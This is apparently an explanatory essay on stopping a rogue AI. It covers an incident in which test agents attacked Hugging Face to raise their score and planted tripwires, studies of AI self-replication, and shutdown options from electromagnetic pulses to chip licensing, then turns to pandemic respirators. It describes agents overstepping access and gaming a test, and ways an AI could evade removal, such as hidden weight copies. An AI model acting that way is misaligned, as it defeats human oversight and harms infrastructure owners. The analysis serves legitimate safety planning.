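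One alternative is a timer that cuts the power unless a person renews it. If OpenAI staff had needed to renew such a timer every 30 minutes, the September run would have ended within half an hour of their decision to stop it. It actually continued for two and a half hours after the alert. An experiment would occasionally be lost because somebody forgot to renew the timer. A timer has no effect on copies in other buildings, and switching a computer off leaves the AI's weights on its disks.

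The last step is to restore systems from backups made before the intrusion, so responders need to know when it began. Agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June and used it to create an unauthorised user account, which responders found on 5 July. Restoring a backup from 1 July could have brought the account back. Backups also have to be kept out of the AI's reach, for example on disks that are disconnected when not in use.

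Restoring a system without removing the original weakness leaves it open to the same attack. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. After the second discovery, it rebuilt the affected machines, database and storage, removed the shared service from the test environment, and blocked the test completely. It also locked away the weights of the models involved. An AI could also restore itself from backups. A copy of its weights on an unplugged disk would be air-gapped, so nobody could find it by searching the network.

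### How fast could copies multiply?

All of these steps become much harder once the AI has a working copy on a computer that the responders do not control. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the number of copies doubles every six hours. After t hours there are

N = 2^(t/6)

copies, which makes 16 after one day and 4,096 after three. The next table compares this with slower doubling. The last row uses the 11 days that OpenAI took to notice its agents' July activity.

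| Delay before anyone responds | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every 2 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 days | 4,096 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 11 days | 18 trillion | 45 | 3 |

The world does not have enough computers for 18 trillion copies, so growth at that speed would have to stop long before reaching that number. The other two columns show how much slower growth would help. Slower growth also makes removal easier. If copies double every six hours, responders have to find and remove more than half of them every six hours to make the number fall, whereas if copies double every two days, removing a little over 8 per cent every six hours is enough.

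The size of the model is one thing that would slow copying. A one-terabyte model takes about two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than four and a half days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A five-gigabyte model takes about half an hour over the same home connection.

Hardware and money are tighter limits for a large model. A one-terabyte model needs about eight AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, to hold it. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, one copy costs $576 a day, and 4,096 copies cost about $2.4 million a day and occupy almost 33,000 chips. An AI could steal computing time instead, but the owners of such expensive machines have good reason to watch for unauthorised use.

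METR described an early version of this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In its scenario, AI agents outside human control acquire money and computers, which they use to run more copies of themselves, and they hide from the authorities. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* says METR thought shutting down hidden clusters of these agents would probably be impractical. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for replication and focused on measuring general autonomy.

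The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of tests the institute built that breaks replication into separate tasks, such as running a copy on new machines and keeping control of a network of them. The tests take place in a closed environment with simulated banks and cloud companies. By 2025 two leading models succeeded in more than 60 per cent of attempts, though the institute thought they would be unlikely to replicate in the real world.

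In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an AI agent could break into an unfamiliar computer, install a working AI model there and hand the task on to it. Live in the Future reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with about 6 per cent for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier. According to TokenFeed, a smaller model that anyone can download took about 50 minutes per copy. If suitable machines were plentiful, a doubling time of six hours would therefore be slow. But Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* notes that Palisade deliberately placed flaws in the target computers. Claude also copied a different model, because it has no access to its own weights.

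Small models could avoid the shortage of hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole sequence and reached all eight test machines in four of five trials, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). However, Zhou and Freeman had made the break-ins trivially easy. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on them.

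Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect such a replicator to double only every few days, which puts it nearer the right-hand side of the table. To show that the hardware would work, Anthropic linked 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each and ran one model across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-word email would take about 17 minutes.

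Such an AI would be too slow to fight responders in real time, but it could be very hard to remove. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describes Kimwolf, a criminal network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. At 15 devices per copy, a network of that size could in theory run 120,000 copies, though devices scattered across homes would work together even more slowly than Anthropic's boxes did. Responders would have no single building to disconnect, and most owners would not know that their television was involved.

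### How close was July to a bid for control?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a rogue AI by Vermeer's broad definition, because they acted outside human control in ways that OpenAI did not intend. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". The incident does not meet the narrower definition from Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI stopped most of the activity within a couple of days of the alert on 19 July.

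It could do so because the agents were still running on OpenAI's own computers and sending commands to Hugging Face's machines from there. They were trying to get a better test score, and moving their weights to somebody else's server would not have helped. Some agents did prepare for the end of their runs by setting up automated tripwires, which sent clues about the scorer back to the message board after the agent had stopped, but the tripwires did not keep the agents running. A large share of the runs, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack largely died down.

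The test conditions were also unusual. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also switched off some of its normal safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that its usual instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. That result is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is little evidence about an AI that has decided to ignore its instructions.

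Despite these differences, one of the investigators who went to OpenAI wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. The July incident does not establish the timing of his forecast, and his company builds such systems. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

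The agents were also unusually easy to notice. They overloaded an internal service until it crashed, left tens of thousands of messages and attacked a company that was keeping records. An AI trying to survive would have had little reason to do any of this. If one agent had quietly put a working copy on a rented server on 8 July, OpenAI could have shut down all the others two weeks later and still missed that copy.

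## Could people stop an AI that has already spread worldwide?

If OpenAI had missed a copy in July, that copy might have spread to several countries before anyone noticed. Vermeer asks what a government could do at that stage. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it can keep running without people maintaining it, and that officials have concluded it is about to cause a catastrophe.

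Vermeer considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. These criteria exclude dividing up networks and cutting the power to a data centre, which are local, and strikes on power stations and computing sites, which he thought would be hard to scale up worldwide. He also leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. That leaves nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that would hunt or hinder the rogue AI. Anything one country can do to the whole world within days is likely to be crude, so the criteria partly explain why these options look so poor.

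### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, which makes them give off a burst of electromagnetic energy. Engineers divide this burst, called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), into three parts. E1 is a very fast pulse that can damage electronics. E2 resembles lightning. E3 lasts much longer and drives currents through long power lines, which can wreck the transformers attached to them. Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it might destroy the computers the AI runs on.

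E1 does its damage by creating a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. For a short piece of metal pointing in the worst direction, the voltage V is roughly the strength of the field E multiplied by the length L:

V = E × L

The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, and a more powerful bomb does not raise it much. At that strength, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can permanently damage small components, and longer wires pick up more.

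Most computers are indoors, though, and buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth, so the same conductor picks up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity, which helps against E1, although it is hard to predict how much. Vermeer suspects that large data centres, the most obvious targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Their power lines are much more exposed, so an attack might leave the chips intact but cut off their electricity.

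Nobody can settle how well an electromagnetic pulse attack would work without carrying one out. The few real examples are old. In July 1962, an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but hardly any equipment at the time contained microchips.

The number of weapons is another difficulty. To produce the strongest field on the ground, a bomb has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up, which limits the area it can cover. One explosion might affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 of them, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer works through an example in which the United States tries to cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land with a field that strong:

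(150,000,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. The American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads is large enough, but many of the warheads and missiles may be unsuitable. The explosions would also need to be spaced out because the air needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that noticed the first explosion could use that time to switch off some of its machines, which can make them less vulnerable. Even if all 150 explosions worked perfectly, nine-tenths of the world's land would lie outside the strongest field.

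For the attack to make sense, it would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. E3 could destroy much of the power grid, and E1 could disable telephones and control systems that people need to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, it might recover first. Shielding is an old non-learning technique, and anyone can look up how to do it. An American military standard from 1999 calls for about 80 decibels of shielding, which reduces the field ten-thousandfold. An AI that expected an attack could put a few important machines inside metal enclosures that shield them this well. Governments could do the same for command posts, but most hospitals and water companies have no such protection.

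Finally, other nuclear powers would have to not shoot back. Missiles launched to disable electronics across several continents would look like the start of a nuclear war, even to allies. The American government could warn other countries first, but they would have to believe the warning within minutes, while an AI might be forging messages.

These conditions also conflict with one another. A pulse is most attractive when nobody knows where the AI is, because it hits every machine in the area. But the attacker must then cover the most ground, which takes the most explosions and does the most harm to people. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power to those sites or to the surrounding region instead. Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be a viable option at all, and the arithmetic supports that conclusion.

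### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies, though its computers would keep running. A shutdown would be hard because the internet consists of many thousands of separate networks with no central control. Vermeer examines three methods, which a government could combine.

One option is to attack the internet's routing. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the information on. The largest networks, Tier 1 providers, connect nearly everyone else. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Such a failure can be hard to fix. In 2020 a large provider's network accidentally prolonged a major outage because it failed to act on its neighbours' attempts to withdraw routes.

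The American government could probably force the providers on its territory to do this, which might isolate the United States. But most Tier 1 providers are probably abroad, no official list of them exists, and monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A newer version of the protocol, BGPSec, protects announcements with digital certificates that ultimately depend on five regional registries. Whoever controlled those registries could cancel the certificates and make large parts of the internet unreachable. For now this would achieve little, because few networks use BGPSec. In a small 2022 survey of network operators, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested it.

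The domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, is more centralised. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all friendly countries. But the root servers have almost 2,000 copies worldwide, and many other machines store recent answers, so Vermeer expects that most lookups would fail only about a day after a shutdown. An AI would barely need DNS anyway, because it could save the numerical addresses itself. A list of a million would take up about four megabytes, less than many photographs.

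The third way is to disconnect the physical links. Networks physically connect to one another in buildings called internet exchange points. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 of these, while another database lists just over 1,000 with more than one network connected. Undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents, and more than 600 were in use or planned in early 2025.

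Traffic is much more concentrated than these totals suggest. A few exchange points in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo handle a disproportionate share, and a 2016 estimate found that 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through a single county in Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of the world's traffic. But the remaining links would be enough for an AI.

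| Method | Who would have to act | What the AI could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | Nearly all Tier 1 providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller networks that it controls |
| Shut down the root servers | Twelve operators, nine with headquarters in the United States | Saved addresses and stored copies of DNS records |
| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, satellites and connections within each country |

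A partial shutdown, like any limit on bandwidth, would do much more to stop a large model from spreading than to stop existing copies from working together. Over a satellite link that carries one megabit per second, a one-terabyte copy would take about 93 days to send, but a 300-word message would take about a sixtieth of a second. A shutdown would therefore be most useful in the first hours or days after an escape, when the AI has few copies and needs to make more, and would lose most of that benefit once the AI has copies on every continent.

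People would lose more, because they use the internet to run payments, power grids, traffic systems, emergency services and parts of their armed forces. They would also need it to find and delete the AI's copies, which all three methods leave intact. Without it, officials might have to coordinate thousands of data centre operators by radio, courier and whatever telephone lines still worked.

Delay also favours the AI, because a copy on a disk is unchanged after six months, while the damage to people grows every day that payments and deliveries fail. Gruetzemacher writes that one way for people to win is to restore electricity but leave the networks and consumer devices disconnected indefinitely. He thinks that replacing all the old computers and network equipment would make people nearly certain the AI was gone, but that they would be unlikely to accept this unless the AI had already come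 close to destroying them.

Gruetzemacher is less concerned than Vermeer that a complete global shutdown is infeasible, because partial disruption can still weaken an AI. It is also easier for people to endure. For example, a government might cut the links between data centres but leave hospitals and banks connected, if it had put them on separate cables beforehand. Otherwise, the same cables would carry both, and the government would have to cut either everything or very little.

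### Sending programs after the AI

People have already used a fixed program to find and delete another across the internet. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster. Welchia deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. Its traffic also disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to help, including Air Canada's.

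Welchia could hunt down Blaster because Blaster was also a fixed program and always looked the same. A rogue AI could change its code, patch the flaw it had used to get in, or write a program to remove the one hunting it. Vermeer therefore considers tools that could adapt, which makes them learned systems. His digital vermin, for example, would use up computing power on pointless calculations and rewrite themselves as conditions changed. Ideally they would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer is prepared to do without one because the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut the vermin down.

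Vermeer rates these tools above his other options, though they are speculative. Hunter/killer AI would do less damage to people's own infrastructure than a pulse or an internet shutdown. It could also have much more computing power than the rogue AI, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to rely on what it could steal from scattered machines. This advantage might make up for the restraints people placed on the hunter/killer AI, if more computing power does make it better at the job. The advantage disappears if the rogue AI already controls the large data centres, or if people have shut them down to stop the rogue AI.

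Even a very good hunter might not finish the task. Suppose the rogue AI has 10,000 copies and the hunter removes each one with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of the others. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none does is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

To have an even chance of removing every copy of the AI, the hunter would need a 99.993 per cent chance of removing each one. This calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, but an AI that wanted to survive would make some harder to find. People could repeat the search, though, and a few surviving copies might be too weak to do much before the next one.

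Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree about when to use AI tools to hunt a rogue AI. Vermeer suggests a layered defence in which these tools might attack the rogue AI first, internet measures would then limit its ability to spread, and HEMP would remain as the last resort. Gruetzemacher would start by cutting the AI off from networks, computers and power, because hunting it does not immediately take these away. He would then use the hunting tool to remove what was left.

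Gruetzemacher's order makes more sense if the AI is spreading quickly, but a hunter travels through the same network as the AI and needs electricity to run. Once people have disconnected a building, they have to carry the hunter in on a drive or reconnect the building long enough for it to work. If they can send somebody to every building, they may not need a hunter, since that person could wipe the disks.

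### Strikes on data centres

Physical attacks can disrupt cloud computing, as happened during a war in 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The attacks knocked out two of the three zones that make up Amazon's cloud service in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

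Amazon reported that Iranian drone strikes on its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain caused structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). It expected recovery to be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes also interrupted banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

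People don't need a nuclear weapon to put a large data centre out of action. This matters for stopping a rogue AI because the biggest models need many expensive chips in one place, and such places are hard to hide. Strikes on electricity supplies could shut down several sites at once after their backup generators ran out of fuel, but would also cut power to homes and hospitals on the same lines.

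However, the attack on Amazon's sites is only weak evidence that strikes would defeat an AI. The third zone in the Emirates stayed up, and Amazon has many data centres elsewhere. An AI with copies in several regions would have the same protection that cloud companies sell to their customers. Even a large model can run on a single server in an ordinary office building, so strikes could greatly reduce the AI's computing power and still leave it running.

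In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose threatening such attacks before a dangerous AI exists. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly corrupting its training runs and eventually by destroying its data centres. In their view, neither side will try to rush ahead if each knows that the other will do this.

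Researchers at RAND criticised the idea almost at once. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined whether it would make competition between the United States and China safer, and Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify a war, and there is no clear threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack. Finally, each side would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a conflict.

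AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a government watching a rival could miss a real breakthrough, or could mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. Trying harder to avoid one mistake tends to make the other more likely.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply to critics that the tension comes from building superintelligence, not from MAIM, since states have strong reasons to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine. They may be right, but this does not answer the objection about targets, because a government that wants to stop a rival may still lack the means to destroy hundreds of sites.

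MAIM is a plan for preventing a superintelligence, so it would have failed by the time an AI had spread worldwide. Some objections to it would then be weaker. If an AI has openly attacked several countries, nobody needs to guess when the threshold has been crossed, although people may still argue about who is responsible. Governments could also regard the AI as a common enemy. But targets would be harder to find, because the AI may be running on machines that have nothing to do with any known AI project.

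Mazarr's own proposal could make a rogue AI harder to stop. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make such attacks pointless by hiding, dispersing and hardening the computers involved. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making America's AI industry more resilient. These measures would probably make war between the two countries less likely, but they would also protect a rogue AI that had taken over the computers, unless staff at each site could still cut the power by hand.

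### What prior agreement would change

The RAND objection about hundreds of targets applies only when one country wants to attack another. China and the United States could each switch off every large data centre on their own territory. An agreement between governments could therefore achieve much of what strikes or nuclear pulses would be meant to do, with far less damage and no risk of retaliation. Vermeer ruled out such cooperation only because he assumed that a crisis would leave no time to negotiate it from scratch.

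The agreement would have to exist before the emergency and work quickly. Suppose 20 countries host the computers that matter, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of acting within the first few hours. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If governments raise each country's chance to 99 per cent by settling in advance who gives the order and practising carrying it out, the chance that all 20 act rises to about 82 per cent. Partial success would still slow the AI down, but it could spread again from any country that failed to act.

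Each government would also worry that the others were cheating. If China shut down its data centres and the United States secretly kept some running, the Americans would gain an economic and perhaps a military advantage. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, so inspectors could use a device as simple as a sealed meter on its power line to check that it was off. They could not detect a few servers in an office this way.

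Governments would need to agree on how far to go as well as when to start. Smith and colleagues report that players in the RAND exercise wanted a detailed plan for this in advance. Gruetzemacher outlines three levels of response. At the lowest level, operators isolate particular systems and can shut down a single facility. At the next, governments close groups of data centres, divide or disconnect networks, and recall autonomous robots. At the highest, they shut down power and industrial production, and accept enormous harm to their own populations because they believe the alternative is worse. Each step up needs more senior approval, and nobody reverses a step until they have checked that the threat is gone.

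He would treat accidents differently. If several AI systems enter an unintended runaway interaction, as trading programs sometimes do, disconnecting them from each other may solve the problem. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, modelled on the rules that halt trading when stock markets fall and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. A breaker should also disconnect the systems if it fails or somebody tampers with it.

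Automation is riskier at the highest level, because a false alarm could kill people. If an automatic national power shutdown had a 1 per cent chance of triggering by mistake each year, it would have an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 years. Gruetzemacher therefore generally opposes circuit breakers for measures this drastic. He allows for an exception if an AI has cut officials off from power station operators, who might then need standing orders to shut down when they hear nothing. But an AI could try to cause a blackout by jamming communications to trigger those orders.

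Some proposals would build the means of stopping an AI into the infrastructure. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI, describes an "off switch" that countries would build together. They would develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI, and could later use that ability to halt the development of the most advanced systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies instead on the threat of sabotage.

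A licensing system for chips is one possible component. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Each chip could carry a fixed circuit that checks a digitally signed licence and disables the chip when the licence expires. Ending renewals would then shut down a rogue AI's copies without anyone having to find them. If each licence lasted 30 days and the renewal dates were evenly spread, half the chips would stop within 15 days and all of them within 30. Shorter licences would stop the AI sooner, but a brief failure at the licensing office could then halt hospitals and businesses, which makes the office a tempting target.

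Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to harden them against skilled attempts to get round them. Governments would also have to ensure that every advanced chip included the mechanism, wherever it was made. Chips sold without it would keep working for years. An AI small enough to run on household devices would not need advanced chips, so it could remain in millions of homes even if licences deprived it of its most powerful hardware.

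## Could protective equipment keep people alive through an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war?

A small AI that survived in millions of homes could take years to remove, and people would have to live through whatever it did in the meantime. They would need to stay alive to resist it and to keep the water and electricity running, although survival alone would not defeat it.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie published a plan called *The four pillars* in October 2025, when he ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home for this work. Everyone else could stay indoors. The plan does not depend on guessing which disease an attacker would use. A vaccine against one engineered pathogen may fail against the next, but every pathogen has to get into the body. People can sterilise food, water and surfaces fairly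 easily. Air is harder to make safe, because lungs have a large surface and people cannot stop breathing for long.

### Respirators, and how many there are

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside:

F = C(outside) / C(inside)

A factor of 100 means that 1 per cent of the particles get in. The factors and prices below are Snyder-Beattie's estimates.

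| Equipment | Protection factor | Particles kept out | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | Less than 90% | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | 90–99% | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | 99–99.9% or more | $20–80 |
| Respirator with a powered fan | About 10,000 | 99.99% | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | 99.9999% | $2,000–10,000 |

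He favours reusable half-face respirators, which have a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. They can work for six months on one set of filters and last more than ten years in storage.

American workplace rules use a more cautious figure. A worker who takes an instrument-based fit test for a half-face respirator, disposable or reusable, must score at least 100, but employers must then assume that the respirator cuts exposure only tenfold on the job. The lower figure allows for slipping straps, beard growth and talking. It is meant to be safe for nearly every trained wearer, so the average one probably gets more protection. Untrained people in a panic might do worse than trained workers.

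Reusable respirators are cheap for the protection they give. Buying one for each of 40 million workers at $50 apiece would cost $2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber. Snyder-Beattie thinks a concentrated effort could supply 30 million for under $500 million, or about $17 each. If the 40 million workers instead used a new disposable respirator every two days for six months, they would need 3.6 billion.

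Fortune (2020) reported that the US federal stockpile held about 13 million N95s when COVID-19 arrived, fewer than one for every three of those workers. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, purchases during the pandemic greatly increased the stockpile's medical supplies. But the Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025) says that the great majority of the stockpile's respirators are still foreign-made, single-use models, and that manufacturers can take months to increase production.

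The location of respirators matters as much as their number. Snyder-Beattie wants critical workers to have one within 24 hours, which would be hard to achieve from a few central warehouses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* therefore proposes storing them in caches for infrastructure workers. There is little sign that such a system is ready. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) concludes that workers could not quickly get nearly enough equipment, and suggests housing key staff at their workplaces. *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (Healthcare Purchasing News, February 2026) describes a GAO finding that two federal programmes do not adequately track whether states could respond to a health emergency.

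### Cleaning the air

People have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, so they also need rooms with clean air. Suppose an infected person breathes out G particles an hour in a room of volume V, and ventilation and filters replace or clean all the air n times an hour. The average concentration settles at:

C = G / (V × n)

Raising the number of air changes per hour (n) from 2 to 4 halves the concentration, and raising it to 20 cuts it to a tenth. In a bedroom of 50 cubic metres, two extra air changes per hour require 100 cubic metres of filtered air an hour, which an ordinary household air cleaner can supply.

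Ultraviolet lamps kill germs in the air instead of trapping them. Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the dead outer layer of human skin, so the lamps can in principle stay on while people are in the room. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues tested the lamps in a room-sized chamber while continuously releasing bacteria into it. The lamps cut the number of live airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent, the same reduction that 184 air changes an hour would achieve.

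Germicidal lamps may do much less in daily life than in a test chamber. A randomised trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, tested conventional germicidal lamps in shared areas. Residents had about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections when the lamps were on, a difference that could have been due to chance. They may have caught many of their infections in places without lamps. Far-ultraviolet lamps might do better, but a building would need them in most of the rooms where people meet.

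Few buildings have such equipment, so Snyder-Beattie also looks at what people could improvise. Household insulation might serve as a filter, and a furnace fan might push air through it. He calls the idea speculative, but his goal is for randomly chosen people to be able to convert a building within two weeks and cut the germs in it at least a thousandfold. He also suggests filling rooms with triethylene glycol, a vapour that appears to kill germs and be safe to breathe, though he wants more studies of its safety and effectiveness first. American factories already make enough each year to treat all the country's industrial floorspace continuously.

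### From six new infections to fewer than one

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if the number is below one. Take a disease in which each case infects six others. Respirators that block 95 per cent of transmission, worn by 80 per cent of people, remove 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 per cent of those infections:

6 × (1 − 0.76) = 1.44

Respirators alone slow the outbreak's growth but don't stop it. If cleaner air then halves the remaining transmission, each case infects 0.72 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would contain about 38,000 new cases with respirators alone and 37 with both measures.

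The result depends heavily on how many people wear the respirators and how contagious the disease is.

| People wearing respirators | Starting at 6, respirators only | Starting at 6, with cleaner air | Starting at 15, with cleaner air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.58 | 1.29 | 3.23 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

If each infected person initially infects 6 others, 88 per cent of people would have to wear respirators to stop the outbreak growing, or 70 per cent with cleaner air. If each infects 15, which is typical of measles, even 90 per cent wearing respirators with cleaner air is not quite enough.

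The example may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the filtering of exhaled air. If respirators filter that too, an infection has to pass through two of them when both people wear one. Two factors of 100 give a combined factor of 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks might stop any disease that spreads between people through the air. However, many reusable respirators release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, so buyers would have to choose models that filter it.

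The example is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that everyone mixes evenly. If the 20 per cent without respirators met only one another, each case among them would infect three others even with cleaner air, and the disease would spread through that fifth of the population. The example also assumes that the disease spreads only through the air. If one of the original six infections came from touch or food, the other five would fall to 0.6 but that one would remain, for a total of 1.6. Finally, air cleaners may not halve what the respirators let through, because they do most for people on opposite sides of a room and little for two people talking face to face.

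An attacker could deliberately break these assumptions. Somebody who released several diseases at once would need only one of them to get past the defences. Repeated releases would also infect people directly, however slowly the disease then spread. At a reproduction number of 0.72, a million direct infections would lead to about 3.6 million cases in total. That is far fewer than in an uncontrolled epidemic, but it could still overwhelm hospitals.

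A pathogen that survived in soil or dust would be even harder to protect against, because filtering infected people's breath would not remove it from the surroundings. Workers might need powered respirators outdoors and sealed rooms with filtered air to come back to. Finland and Switzerland have built shelters with this kind of protection for most of their people, but together these could hold only about 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

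### A disease that nobody has noticed

This equipment protects people only while they are using it. If a disease spreads for weeks before anyone falls seriously ill, people have no reason to put their respirators on during those weeks.

Ordinary genetic tests can miss a new disease because they look for sequences specified in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a nasal swab or sewage. A fixed program can then flag any unfamiliar sequence that becomes steadily more common, so this method does not require a learned system.

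Snyder-Beattie wants such monitoring to give at least a month's warning before most of the world is infected. In the fast case he assumes, infections double every three days, so they grow about a thousandfold in a month. The monitoring would then have to detect the threat by the time roughly 0.1 per cent of people, or 8 million, had been infected. Half the world would be infected 27 days later.

Finding one carrier at that stage is not especially difficult. If 0.1 per cent of people carry the disease, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one:

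1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

But a single unfamiliar genetic sequence is weak evidence of a threat, since most unfamiliar microbes are harmless. Scientists would need repeated samples, taken in the right places, to see that it was spreading. Daily tests of a city's sewage cannot detect an outbreak on another continent until travellers bring the microbe to the city.

Snyder-Beattie estimates that the first monitoring programmes could meet his target by the end of 2027 for less than $100 million a year. He expects detection to favour defenders in the long run, because recognising a dangerous organism should be easier than designing one. According to 80,000 Hours, his team thinks the whole plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, but this is an expert judgement about equipment that is mostly not yet in place.

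### Fallout and famine

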